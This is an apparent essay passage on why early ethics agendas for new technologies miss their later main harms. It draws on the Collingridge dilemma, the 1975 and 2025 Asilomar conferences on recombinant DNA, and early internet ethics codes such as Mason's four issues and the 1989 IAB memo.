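# Why early ethics agendas for a technology miss its eventual main harms

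## What an ethics agenda is and how to compare it with later harms

An ethics agenda is the set of concerns that a group chooses to write down and work on while a technology is new. Scientists draw up agendas at conferences, philosophers in journals, companies in codes of conduct and officials in commission reports. These agendas matter because they steer research money, rules and public attention toward some dangers and, usually, away from others. Years later, one can compare an agenda with the technology's main harms, meaning those that proved largest by a stated measure such as deaths, injuries, money lost or people affected. The two often match badly. Genetic engineering, the internet, robotics and social media all had early agendas and have been in use long enough for this comparison. Understanding why the agendas differed from the later harms, and by how much, could help AI researchers,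 who are still choosing what to work on.

A mismatch can arise in two ways. People may not have known what was coming, or they may have known or been able to find out, but a selection effect kept the concern off the agenda. A selection effect is a process that makes some concerns more likely than others to reach an agenda, for reasons other than their seriousness. For instance, a danger that fits the expertise of the people drafting the agenda is more likely to be included than an equally serious one that belongs to nobody's field.

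### The Collingridge dilemma

The classic account of the ignorance explanation is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions he began with for avoiding a technology's bad effects. Someone must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and someone must be able to change it to avoid them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, engineers can easily alter a design, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which alteration to make. This is usually called the information problem, and *The Collingridge Dilemma* (Morozov, 2012) quotes the best-known version of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Later the effects are clear, but other technologies, businesses and habits have grown up around the design,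 so changing it means changing many other things. This is usually called the power problem.

By "ignorance", Collingridge meant that a person cannot list all the possible outcomes of a decision, whereas a person deciding under risk can list them and give each a probability. Calculating expected harm doesn't help under ignorance, because the harm that matters may be missing from the list. Early agendas will therefore contain errors, but ignorance alone gives no reason to expect those errors to lean a particular way, such as toward alarm or complacency, or toward accidents or misuse. If ignorance were the only cause, the errors made about different technologies should scatter. A selection effect would push them in the same direction each time, which is a reason to look at several technologies together.

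His own example was the car. He argued that in 1908 people could still have changed its design and use easily, but could not have anticipated air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Hansard (1908), the official record of Parliament, contains a House of Lords debate on motor cars from July of that year. Lord Willoughby, who opened the debate, spent most of his speech on dust, which he said spoiled a market gardener's produce at Brentford, smothered cottagers on Sunday afternoons and set the poor against the rich. He was also uneasy about horse-breeding, since the army needed horses. He gave one paragraph to motor accidents, having counted 932 in newspaper reports from 1907, with 215 deaths. Lord Montagu, a keen motorist, replied that 60,000 cars and 40,000 motor cycles, each running 100 miles a week, would cover over 500 million miles a year, and that about 1,000 accidents seemed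 very few for that distance.

Collingridge was about half right in this case. Neither lord mentioned exhaust fumes, but Willoughby did mention deaths, though he ranked them below the dust. *Locked into the car*, Nic Raghnaill's 2014 working paper on how Australia adopted the car, quotes a blunter warning from *The Argus* eight years earlier, in 1900, that "a machine of steel and brass will delight in killing people". She gives a 2014 World Health Organization figure of 1.24 million road deaths a year worldwide. The two lords had no idea how many miles people would one day drive, so Montagu's rate per mile could look tolerable even though the total would become enormous.

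Croy's main objection to the dilemma is that ignorance comes in degrees. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, makes the point more concretely. A new technology can carry an old risk. If a novel process gives off a familiar pollutant, for example, chemists already know how it behaves. The article argues that risks have been harder to control where the danger depends on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or where the causal mechanism is itself new. This complicates the contrast between scatter and lean. Even an honest, unbiased committee might anticipate toxic waste better than changes in behaviour, so a lean of that kind would not prove a selection effect.

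Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, so he did not ask for better lists. He advised people to prefer corrigible decisions, in which mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone cheaply, and to keep several technical options open. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma far more than they engage with his response to it. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody in 1908 could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody had thought of. Deciding where to pay for flexibility requires some forecast of what might go wrong. That objection seems sound, and if it is, Collingridge's approach still needs a list of possible harms.

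### Anticipatory ethics

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems before it is in wide use. The philosopher James Moor made an influential case for it in *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2005), with genetic technology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology in mind. In a 2005 journal editorial, Brey, Floridi and Grodzinsky asked for more resources for similar work. Moor divided a technology's life into three stages. At its introduction, it is an expensive curiosity with few users. During permeation, its price falls and devices become standardised. In the power stage, it is cheap and widespread. He proposed that ethical problems increase as a technology's social impact grows.

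An ethicist who writes at the introduction stage therefore sees the fewest problems the technology will ever have. Moor argued that ethicists should not wait. They should "learn about the technology as it is developing" (quoted in Brey 2012, *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*), project and assess its likely consequences, and repeat this as the technology changes. He wanted them to work alongside scientists and engineers, and to offer more practical guidance than an abstract moral theory gives.

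Moor did not give a procedure, but Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, did in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012). Brey says an ethicist can stick to generic issues, which will arise however the technology develops. For example, it was clear early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste. The ethicist can instead forecast particular products and uses, which turns up many more issues but is sometimes wrong. Brey chooses forecasting and asks for it at three levels. At the level of the technology (methods for splitting or fusing nuclei, say), the ethicist asks engineers what the techniques are and how they are likely to develop. At the levels of artifacts (reactors, bombs, smoke detectors) and applications (a particular use, by particular people, in a particular setting), the ethicist consults existing forecasts, surveys experts, holds roundtables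 and, if these yield too little, carries out a new study of possible futures.

The next stage is identification. The ethicist translates each value on a list into observable conditions, then checks each forecast against them. Privacy, for example, becomes the ability to control who has access to information about oneself, and the ethicist asks whether the projected system is likely to let people keep that control. In the evaluation stage, the ethicist judges how important each issue is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and which other values it conflicts with. Optional further stages cover applying the results to design, assigning responsibilities and advising governments.

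Brey offers a checklist of values under four headings (harms and risks, rights, distributive justice, and well-being and the common good) but concedes that any checklist is incomplete. Most would miss the question of whether robots should have rights, for example. He therefore tells ethicists to survey the literature as well, and to draw on their own intuitions or the moral views of the people affected. But ethicists who rely on the survey will miss whatever earlier writers left out. Brey sees a similar problem with a rival method, which builds scenarios of future moral controversy. He points out that people may argue fiercely about something they have misunderstood, and may never argue about an important problem because the system is too complex for them to notice it.

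Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, admits that forecasts have often been completely wrong, and thinks they are more reliable over one to five years than over thirty. This is a problem for an ethics agenda because the worst harms of a technology can take longer than five years to appear, as they did with the car.

### Comparing a list with what followed

Testing an agenda starts with a single dated document, because people later overestimate how much they foresaw. The researcher lists the document's concerns in its own terms and notes how much weight each received. The researcher then chooses a measure of harm, preferably before looking up what happened, and uses it to sort the concerns.

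A harm is anticipated if it was on the agenda and later happened. A harm is omitted if it happened but was not on the agenda, even if an outsider foresaw it. A misplaced concern was right about the kind of harm but wrong about the product, the actor or the cause. A concern is unrealised if the harm has not happened and there is no good evidence that anyone prevented it. An averted harm is one that would probably have happened if nobody had acted on the concern.

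Suppose a city's safety committee publishes five concerns about delivery drones in the year the drones begin flying. Fifteen years later, a researcher chooses serious injuries as the measure of harm and goes through the hospital records.

| Concern on the list | What happened over fifteen years | People injured | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones drop parcels on pedestrians | They did | 300 | Anticipated |
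| Batteries catch fire on customers' doorsteps | Doorsteps were safe, but batteries burned at the charging depots and hurt staff | 200 | Misplaced |
| Drones collide with airliners | None did. The city banned flights near its airport; a similar city with no ban had two collisions | 0 | Averted |
| Criminals use drones to drop explosives | None did, and nobody took precautions | 0 | Unrealised |
| Noise keeps residents awake | It did, for 400,000 people | 0 | Anticipated |
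| (Not on the list) | People fell from roofs while fetching stranded parcels | 900 | Omitted |

The committee did respectably by number of concerns, since two of its five came true as written and a third was close. It did poorly by number of injuries. Only 300 of the 1,400 people hurt, about 21%, were hurt in a way the list described, or 36% if the depot fires are included. The other 64% were hurt in falls from roofs, which nobody on the committee had thought of. But if the researcher had measured harm by the number of people affected, noise would have been by far the largest harm, and the committee had predicted it.

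The wording of the entries matters nearly as much. If the committee had written "batteries catch fire" without mentioning doorsteps, its misplaced concern would have counted as a correct forecast. Brey's checklist has an even broader entry, "harms to society", and it is hard to think of a main harm that it wouldn't cover. Broad entries are fine in a checklist, which is meant to prompt questions, but an entry can count as a forecast only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong later.

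### What the comparison leaves open

The method does not determine which harms are the main ones. A cottager on the Brentford road in 1908 and a statistician a century later would give different answers, and the cottager would not be wrong. Deaths and money are also easier to count than lost privacy or trust, so a measure that looks neutral can favour harms that leave records. Using two or three measures can show that the ranking depends on the measure, but it does not establish which measure to use.

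There is also no natural point at which to stop waiting for a predicted harm, so calling it "unrealised" is always provisional. Telling an unrealised harm from an averted one takes evidence about what would have happened otherwise, which the invented city supplied but real history often does not. The starting point for the comparison is also unclear. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". An agenda can look better or worse depending on whether one takes the version from the laboratory years or the one from the year the product went on sale.

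An ethics agenda also depends on who wrote it. The Lords spent their time on dust partly because Willoughby had put down a question about it. His speech didn't cover the full range of opinion at the time. Montagu replied that he hoped new road surfaces would soon deal with the dust, and an earlier warning in *The Argus* said that cars would kill people. An omission from one document shows what one group left out. To say more about a field, one needs a document that influenced funding or rules, or that others copied, and at least one rival list from the same years to compare it with. For the car in 1908, the obvious candidate is the 1906 report of the Royal Commission on motor cars, which Willoughby was quoting from.

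## How the organisers of Asilomar narrowed the question about genetic engineering

Unlike the car debate, the early debate about genetic engineering left a written agenda. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on how to work safely with recombinant DNA. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted their recommendations as interim rules. Critics who did not attend had written down other concerns. The two lists differ largely because the organisers had decided beforehand that the conference would deal with laboratory accidents and leave out deliberate uses of the technique. This is scope-setting by insiders, in which the people who will do the research decide which questions to ask about it.

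Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them together. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies it every time it divides, and may also make the protein that the DNA codes for.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

The alarm over genetic engineering began in 1971 with an experiment planned in the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, rang Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed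 account of these years, though Fredrickson directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and so had a stake in how the rules turned out.

Mertz also doubted that anyone should be developing genetic engineering at all. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces this doubt to a class at MIT in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. Berg knew this wider debate too. According to his recollection in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, he and about eighty others at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 argued until midnight about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. The press had also taken up the debate. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, describes how widely people were already using the phrase "human genetic engineering" in the early 1970s, often with dread.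 Berg and Mertz therefore knew of both questions from the start, but only Pollack's, whether the bacteria might escape and make people ill, reached the agenda.

In 1973 the technique became much easier. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used a single enzyme to prepare DNA for joining, and with Berg's student John Morrow they copied frog DNA in bacteria. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, and he picked its other members. Cohen reportedly asked to join, but Berg turned him down because he wanted cancer researchers.

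In July 1974 the committee published its conclusions as a letter. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new abilities to resist antibiotics or make toxins, by means of plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA

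In their 1974 letter, Paul Berg and his colleagues reasoned that *E. coli* can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a new gene might spread from a laboratory strain to strains that infect people. They admitted that they were judging potential risk and had few experimental data. Even so, everyone appears to have complied with the pause they requested, and some scientists put important work on hold. They also called for an international meeting of "involved scientists" to discuss biohazards, which largely settled who would attend and what they would discuss.

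### Who came, and what they could discuss

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people the session chairs had chosen, people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA work, and experts who could help assess the hazards. Berg had the final say over the list.

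Few of the scientists involved knew much about infection, even though it was the subject. Many of those entering the field had trained as biochemists. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder's remark that such people did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection by the organisms they worked on. At the conference, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. The panel sheepishly conceded that they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, thought the meeting also needed ecologists.

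The organisers had briefly considered inviting people to talk about ethics. One organiser, the working group chair Donald Brown, wrote to Signer for his views on hazards. Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and he did not receive an invitation. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group to which Signer belonged. The signatories, themselves geneticists and molecular biologists, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

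David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, announced at the opening session that participants were not to discuss the genetic engineering of human beings or military uses of the technique. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects the reasons that he and Berg gave then and later. Baltimore argued that human genetic engineering was so full of values and politics that it would muddle the technical discussion. He later recalled that the scientists felt unqualified to settle ethical questions for everyone else. Berg recalled that they felt they had no control over germ warfare, and that it seemed better to deal with the immediate issue than to take on every ethical dilemma about future medical uses as well. There was also little time. In a 1995 article, Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer added that the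 excluded applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent".

The organisers' stronger reasons were that three and a half days is short and that biologists have no special authority on eugenics. Their argument that other concerns were less imminent is weaker. They asked speakers to play down the benefits of the research, but Berg recalled that gene therapy and improved crops came up anyway, as hopes. Participants could therefore discuss future benefits without giving the same attention to future misuse. Military use was not a remote idea either. The conference's own working group on plasmids wrote that "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" lay in military applications, and urged governments to ban them by treaty. The organisers left this warning out of the final statement.

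### Matching containment to experiments

Within these limits, the scientists worked carefully. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out two principles: scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment keeps organisms in the laboratory. Biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner championed at the meeting, uses weakened bacteria and carriers that can barely survive outside it, so that an escape matters less. The organisers then sorted experiments into four levels of risk.

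| Level | Main precautions | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids up by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes a mist | Copying DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inward, weakened bacteria or carriers | Copying DNA from animal viruses, or unsorted DNA from mammals |
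| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms | The most dangerous work with organisms that cause disease |

Under this scheme, Morrow's frog experiment would have needed low-risk precautions. Berg's shelved SV40 experiment would have needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain of *E. coli*. The organisers put off some work, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. They expected to loosen or tighten these rules as evidence came in.

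Getting agreement took some pressure. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained what might happen to scientists if somebody got hurt. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that one of them, Alexander Capron, told the room it was "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. The organisers stayed up late drafting a statement. They expected to lose a vote and hoped to avoid one, but Brenner called for a show of hands and the participants supported them overwhelmingly. Four or five people opposed the statement as a whole, among them Cohen and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure.

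The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They bound anyone who took NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily. Asilomar became a model for other fields, and AI researchers met at the same site in 2017 to agree on principles.

### What followed

When the conference met, the Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme. Five Soviet scientists attended, and *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) says that members of the delegation were involved in the programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which seemed to have dealt with the problem, came into force a month after the conference, but the Soviet government violated it for years. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, said that the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Among other things, its scientists used recombinant DNA to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria.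 The 1974 letter had warned that someone might make similar bacteria by accident. In the terms set out earlier, this was a misplaced concern, right about the organism but wrong about who would make it and why, while deliberate weapons-making was an omitted harm.

The harm from the omission is hard to estimate. No death from a genetically engineered weapon is on record. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but that strain was natural. A discussion at Asilomar would not have stopped a programme whose participants could have kept quiet. Baltimore has suggested to Grace that worry about engineered weapons drew attention away from natural ones, which he thinks are still the more promising choice for an attacker.

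In June 1974, a month before the moratorium letter appeared with his signature, Cohen described the joining technique to Stanford's licensing office as an invention. Stanford applied for a patent that November on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Berg knew about the application before the conference because Morrow, baffled at being left out as an inventor, wrote to him in January 1975. Cobb reports that Berg was horrified. Stanford officials and biochemists then discussed how it would look for the university to seek a patent while some of its scientists were telling others to go slow. Most participants at Asilomar never heard about the application. Robert Helling, another collaborator who felt shut out, asked Cohen about it during the meeting, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

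Boyer co-founded Genentech, the company that first made human insulin in bacteria, in April 1976. The patents brought Stanford and the University of California about $255 million from 468 licensees before they expired in 1997. The industry has helped people with diabetes, but commercial competition soon strained the safety rules, and a UCSF group broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene. Cohen argued that Stanford could use the patent to promote safety by requiring licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. But Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology in those commercial races.

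In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, died four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with an engineered virus carrying a corrective gene, to which his immune system reacted violently. The scientists at Asilomar had worried about people catching an engineered virus by accident, but doctors gave Gelsinger his in a trial he had volunteered for. Questions about money also returned, because the lead researcher had founded a company with an interest in the treatment. The NIH committee that grew out of the recombinant DNA debate had by then extended its work to gene therapy and had reviewed this trial in advance, so the narrow agenda had not kept the committee from widening its scope. The danger has not passed. In November 2026 Fierce Biotech reported, citing Chinese state media, that the authorities had dismissed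 two researchers over a child's death in a gene-editing study.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. He presented his work at an international summit in Hong Kong chaired by David Baltimore, who had ruled human genetic engineering out of discussion at Asilomar 43 years earlier. Baltimore called the case a failure of self-regulation by scientists. A third edited child was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Between 1975 and 2018 others had taken up ethics, notably the Human Genome Project, which had its own ethics programme.

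In 1996 American farmers began planting soybeans engineered to survive the herbicide glyphosate. Many then sprayed glyphosate year after year, which killed susceptible weeds and left resistant ones to breed. Scientists have now found resistance in more than 50 weed species, although some evolved it where nobody grew engineered crops. The economist Charles Benbrook estimated in 2012 that herbicide-tolerant crops had led American farmers to use an extra 239 million kilograms of herbicide over sixteen years, a figure that other researchers dispute. The Asilomar organisers warned in their summary statement that "serious problems may arise" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, but this warning, like Brey's "harms to society", is too broad to count as a forecast.

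Ignorance explains the omission of herbicide-resistant weeds better than it explains the other omissions. The weeds resulted from how farmers responded to a convenient product, not from the escape of a dangerous organism. Even an unbiased committee might have missed that kind of risk, though a weed scientist could have helped, since weeds resistant to another herbicide had been found in Washington State by 1970. The organisers knew about the other dangers in at least general terms. They had heard about eugenics and weapons for years, and Berg had Morrow's letter about the patent.

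Measured by deaths, the known harms of genetic engineering so far are small compared with those of cars, so Asilomar's omissions do not appear enormous. Better laboratory safety would not have solved any of the concerns that Asilomar left out.

### Were the feared epidemics averted?

The epidemics that participants discussed at Asilomar never happened. The rules may have prevented them, or such epidemics may never have been likely.

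If containment had been preventing harmful accidents, they should have become more common once scientists relaxed it. In 1977 experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was not at serious risk of becoming an epidemic pathogen. The NIH began to relax its rules in earnest at the end of 1978. By 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. In 2004 Berg put the number of experiments at hundreds of millions, with no documented harm to public health.

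The safeguards were also weaker than their designers thought. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that he and others had re-examined the supposedly crippled strains of *E. coli* and found that they could survive by feeding on the contents of broken wild bacteria. Biologists have also learned that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the laboratory work was less novel than it seemed. The harms feared from ordinary experiments are therefore rightly described as "unrealised".

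The test provides much less evidence about the experiments that the organisers put off. Regulators loosened the rules first where the evidence was reassuring and kept special precautions for work on toxins and dangerous pathogens. Nobody has run hundreds of millions of those experiments in ordinary laboratories. Church also cites researchers who added an immune-system gene to mousepox, a virus that infects mice, and unexpectedly made it deadlier. The rules may have prevented harm in this smaller class of work.

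The scientists were not necessarily foolish to worry about harms that never occurred. Berg told Grace that most of his committee privately thought there was little or no risk, but that none of them could say it was zero. Their caution was therefore not a forecast of disaster. Fredrickson argues that a fair judge should ignore the absence of disasters altogether, since nobody in 1975 could have known of it. That seems right for judging the scientists, but the absence of disasters is the most important evidence of how well their list matched the later harms.

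### Why the organisers drew the line where they did

Critics think the narrow agenda served the scientists' interests. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is a model of scientific self-regulation, which can secure scientists' autonomy in the short run but has eventually bred distrust. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that treating the issue as one of laboratory hazards kept it in the hands of people who ran laboratories. Cobb says participants accepted some rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones.

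There is good evidence that the organisers feared legislation. Brenner repeatedly warned the meeting that if scientists did nothing, the public would condemn them and legislation would follow. Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Boyer, who disliked the whole affair, later said that the attempt to avoid government regulation had seemed self-serving to him. The scientists did keep control, though only after a struggle. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments for three months in 1976, and members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but Congress passed none of them.

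Berg and Baltimore defend the narrow agenda as necessary for agreement. They told Grace that the conference succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions, and that a similar attempt over stem cells failed because the dispute there was about values. The final morning partly supports their view. Participants quarrelled over definitions of hazard until lunch, and one man shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's report. The same people probably couldn't have settled eugenics in that time. Fear of regulation can't fully explain the narrow agenda, because Berg and his colleagues raised the alarm themselves and accepted delays to their own research.

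One weakness in this defence is that the organisers overestimated how fragile the agreement was. They expected to lose a vote that they won easily, so there may have been room to discuss a little more. They could have briefly announced the patent without asking anyone to settle a question of values. Berg worried that publicity about it might derail the talks on safety, a motive that both defenders and critics of the organisers could cite. Participants might well have trusted the recommendations less if they had known about the patent, which is also a reason to have told them.

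What happened to the excluded topics could help separate the two explanations. If the organisers left them out only to get through the agenda, they could have referred them to another body with a deadline. Baltimore did something similar for weapons when he wrote to the American arms control agency after the conference to ask whether the new convention covered recombinant DNA. For the other topics, Berg recalled a looser understanding that others would take up each issue once it became "imminent and estimable", but nobody was responsible for deciding when that was. Stanford had already applied for its patent three months before the conference.

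The scientists' motives matter less to the accuracy of the agenda than it might seem. A scientist who wants to protect self-government and one who just wants an agreement by noon will both favour problems that laboratories can fix and leave out problems of ownership, intent and use. The agenda's errors therefore lean in one direction, as one would expect from a selection effect.

### The 2025 meeting

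If a small group of insiders caused the gaps, a broader group should close them. In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy held an anniversary conference at Asilomar that came close to testing this. Its 300 participants came from six continents and included social scientists, policymakers, activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities. A fifth were younger researchers. Cobb, who took part, describes five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and public involvement.

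This agenda covered some topics omitted in 1975. Biological weapons had their own theme, and participants spent hours discussing how to measure environmental risks. They also discussed who should own and control biotechnology. Instead of a single statement, they published 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of those present.

Even so, Cobb lists three large subjects that they did not debate. One was human genetic engineering, including editing embryos and selecting them for desirable traits. Another was gene drives, genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population and could wipe out malarial mosquitoes in a region, with consequences that are hard to predict. The third was gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter viruses to learn how dangerous they might become. The organisers had not wanted these gaps. They had drawn attention to gain-of-function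 research, and critics of gene drives were among the guests.

The insiders' choice of scope therefore can't explain every omission. Cobb suggests that the participants were focused on applications of the technology, and gain-of-function research has no commercial applications. He also notes that interest in gene drives has cooled, partly because malaria vaccines now exist. Human embryo editing has had its own series of international summits, most recently in 2023, so people who cared about it could discuss it there. That is a less troubling reason for an omission than any available in 1975, though it applies much less well to embryo selection.

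In 2025, the successors to the scientists of 1975 hardly discussed gain-of-function research, which could be their most important omission. Some people believe that such work caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions. Cobb calls that claim mistaken, and many virologists think the virus spread naturally from animals, but several American intelligence agencies lean toward a laboratory-related accident, mostly with low confidence. A laboratory accident would not by itself show that anyone had altered the virus, but it would be the kind of event that the scientists of 1975 feared.

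## How early internet ethics carried over the categories of older computing

The internet had no equivalent of Asilomar, where a committee could decide at the start which dangers to discuss. People who wrote about internet ethics often worked from lists that others had drawn up for earlier computers. Under this selection effect, called inheritance, a concern reaches the new agenda because it was on the old one, while a danger that wasn't on it needs somebody to argue for it. The old lists covered mainframes (large central computers that served a whole organisation), offices, and later a small network of researchers who mostly trusted one another.

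Müller, in *The History of Digital Ethics*, observes that digital ethics has often mirrored worries about the technologies that computers replaced. When data processing spread through industry and government, ethicists worried about privacy, data security and the power that comes with access to information. He notes that these issues are older than writing, since they also arise in village gossip. Inherited concerns can therefore be sound, but people risk also inheriting assumptions about who uses the machines, how many there are and who pays.

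### Lists for record keepers and researchers

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), appointed a committee to study the harm that automated record-keeping might do. Its members included state legislators, a union official, managers from government and business, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Most of them saw no urgent problem at first, but they heard more than 100 witnesses and changed their minds. Their report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, came out in 1973. They concluded that record systems could now affect people much more easily than people could affect the systems, and they proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice with five principles:

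- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must have a way to find out what their records contain and how organisations use them.
- People must have a way to stop information collected for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must have a way to correct their records.
- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

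In a foreword, Richardson's successor, Caspar Weinberger, predicted that computers linked by fast networks would become the main way of keeping records about people. But the committee members' own experience was with institutions such as welfare departments, hospitals and credit bureaux. A person usually knew that such an institution had a file on them, and could write to the institution.

Thirteen years later, *Four Ethical Issues of the Information Age*, by Richard Mason, a professor of management information systems, reduced the field to privacy, accuracy, property and access. Most of his cases involved institutions. Florida officials had posted monitors in the bathrooms of a Tallahassee college to record every 15 seconds which fixtures people were using, because legislators suspected that building codes were too strict. A bank foreclosed on a Los Angeles couple, the Marches, because its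 computer showed a missed mortgage payment, although the husband had a stamped coupon proving he had paid. Under property, Mason asked who should own the knowledge that programmers extracted from experts and built into software. That question fits today's arguments about AI training better than anything on the early web. Under access, he warned that expensive terminals and database fees were making many people "information poor".

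The first influential list of ethical rules written for the internet itself followed an attack. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled thousands of computers. Two months later the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the network's technical development, published a two-page memo, *Ethics and the Internet* (1989). The board called it unethical to seek unauthorised access, disrupt the network's intended use, waste people's time or computer capacity, destroy the integrity of information, or compromise users' privacy.

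These rules suited a network of colleagues. The board described the users as researchers, from computer scientists to astronomers. The US government provided many of the resources, and the board called access "a privilege", which a badly behaved user could presumably lose. The board promised to look for ways to make the network harder to disrupt, but warned that such security might be extremely expensive and inhibit the free flow of information. It ultimately held the users responsible for the network's health, which was reasonable when they had jobs and reputations to protect. Even Morris belonged to this community, and a court convicted him in 1990.

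The Computer Ethics Institute's *The Ten Commandments for Computer Ethics* followed in 1992, written in mock-biblical English. Computer users were not to harm people, interfere with others' work, snoop in their files, steal, bear false witness, copy software without paying, use others' machines without permission or appropriate their intellectual output. They were also to think about the social consequences of the programs they wrote and to show consideration. None of these rules is specific to networks, and all of them could have applied to a shared office computer in 1975.

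Some writers openly carried the old categories over to the internet. *Ethical and social issues of the Internet*, an essay from the years when the US government was planning a national "information infrastructure", concedes that Mason had not specifically mentioned the internet, but uses his four issues to bring some logic to what people had treated as a wild frontier. Freeman and Peace (2005), in *Revisiting Mason*, wrote that his paper had guided the field for almost 20 years, and wondered whether the issues had become dated. Hambridge (1995), in *Netiquette Guidelines*, continued the Internet Activities Board's approach of asking users to behave well, giving organisations a minimum set of network etiquette rules to adapt for their own users.

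Mason's headings are broad enough to cover nearly any later problem, so reusing them was reasonable. But someone who starts from "property" or "access" will probably look for new cases of those issues before asking what else strangers might do to each other on a public network.

### Broadcasting and telephone rules in the disputes of the 1990s

By the mid-1990s the public was coming online, and politicians took over part of the ethics agenda. They also borrowed their categories from older technologies, though mostly from broadcasting and the telephone rather than computing.

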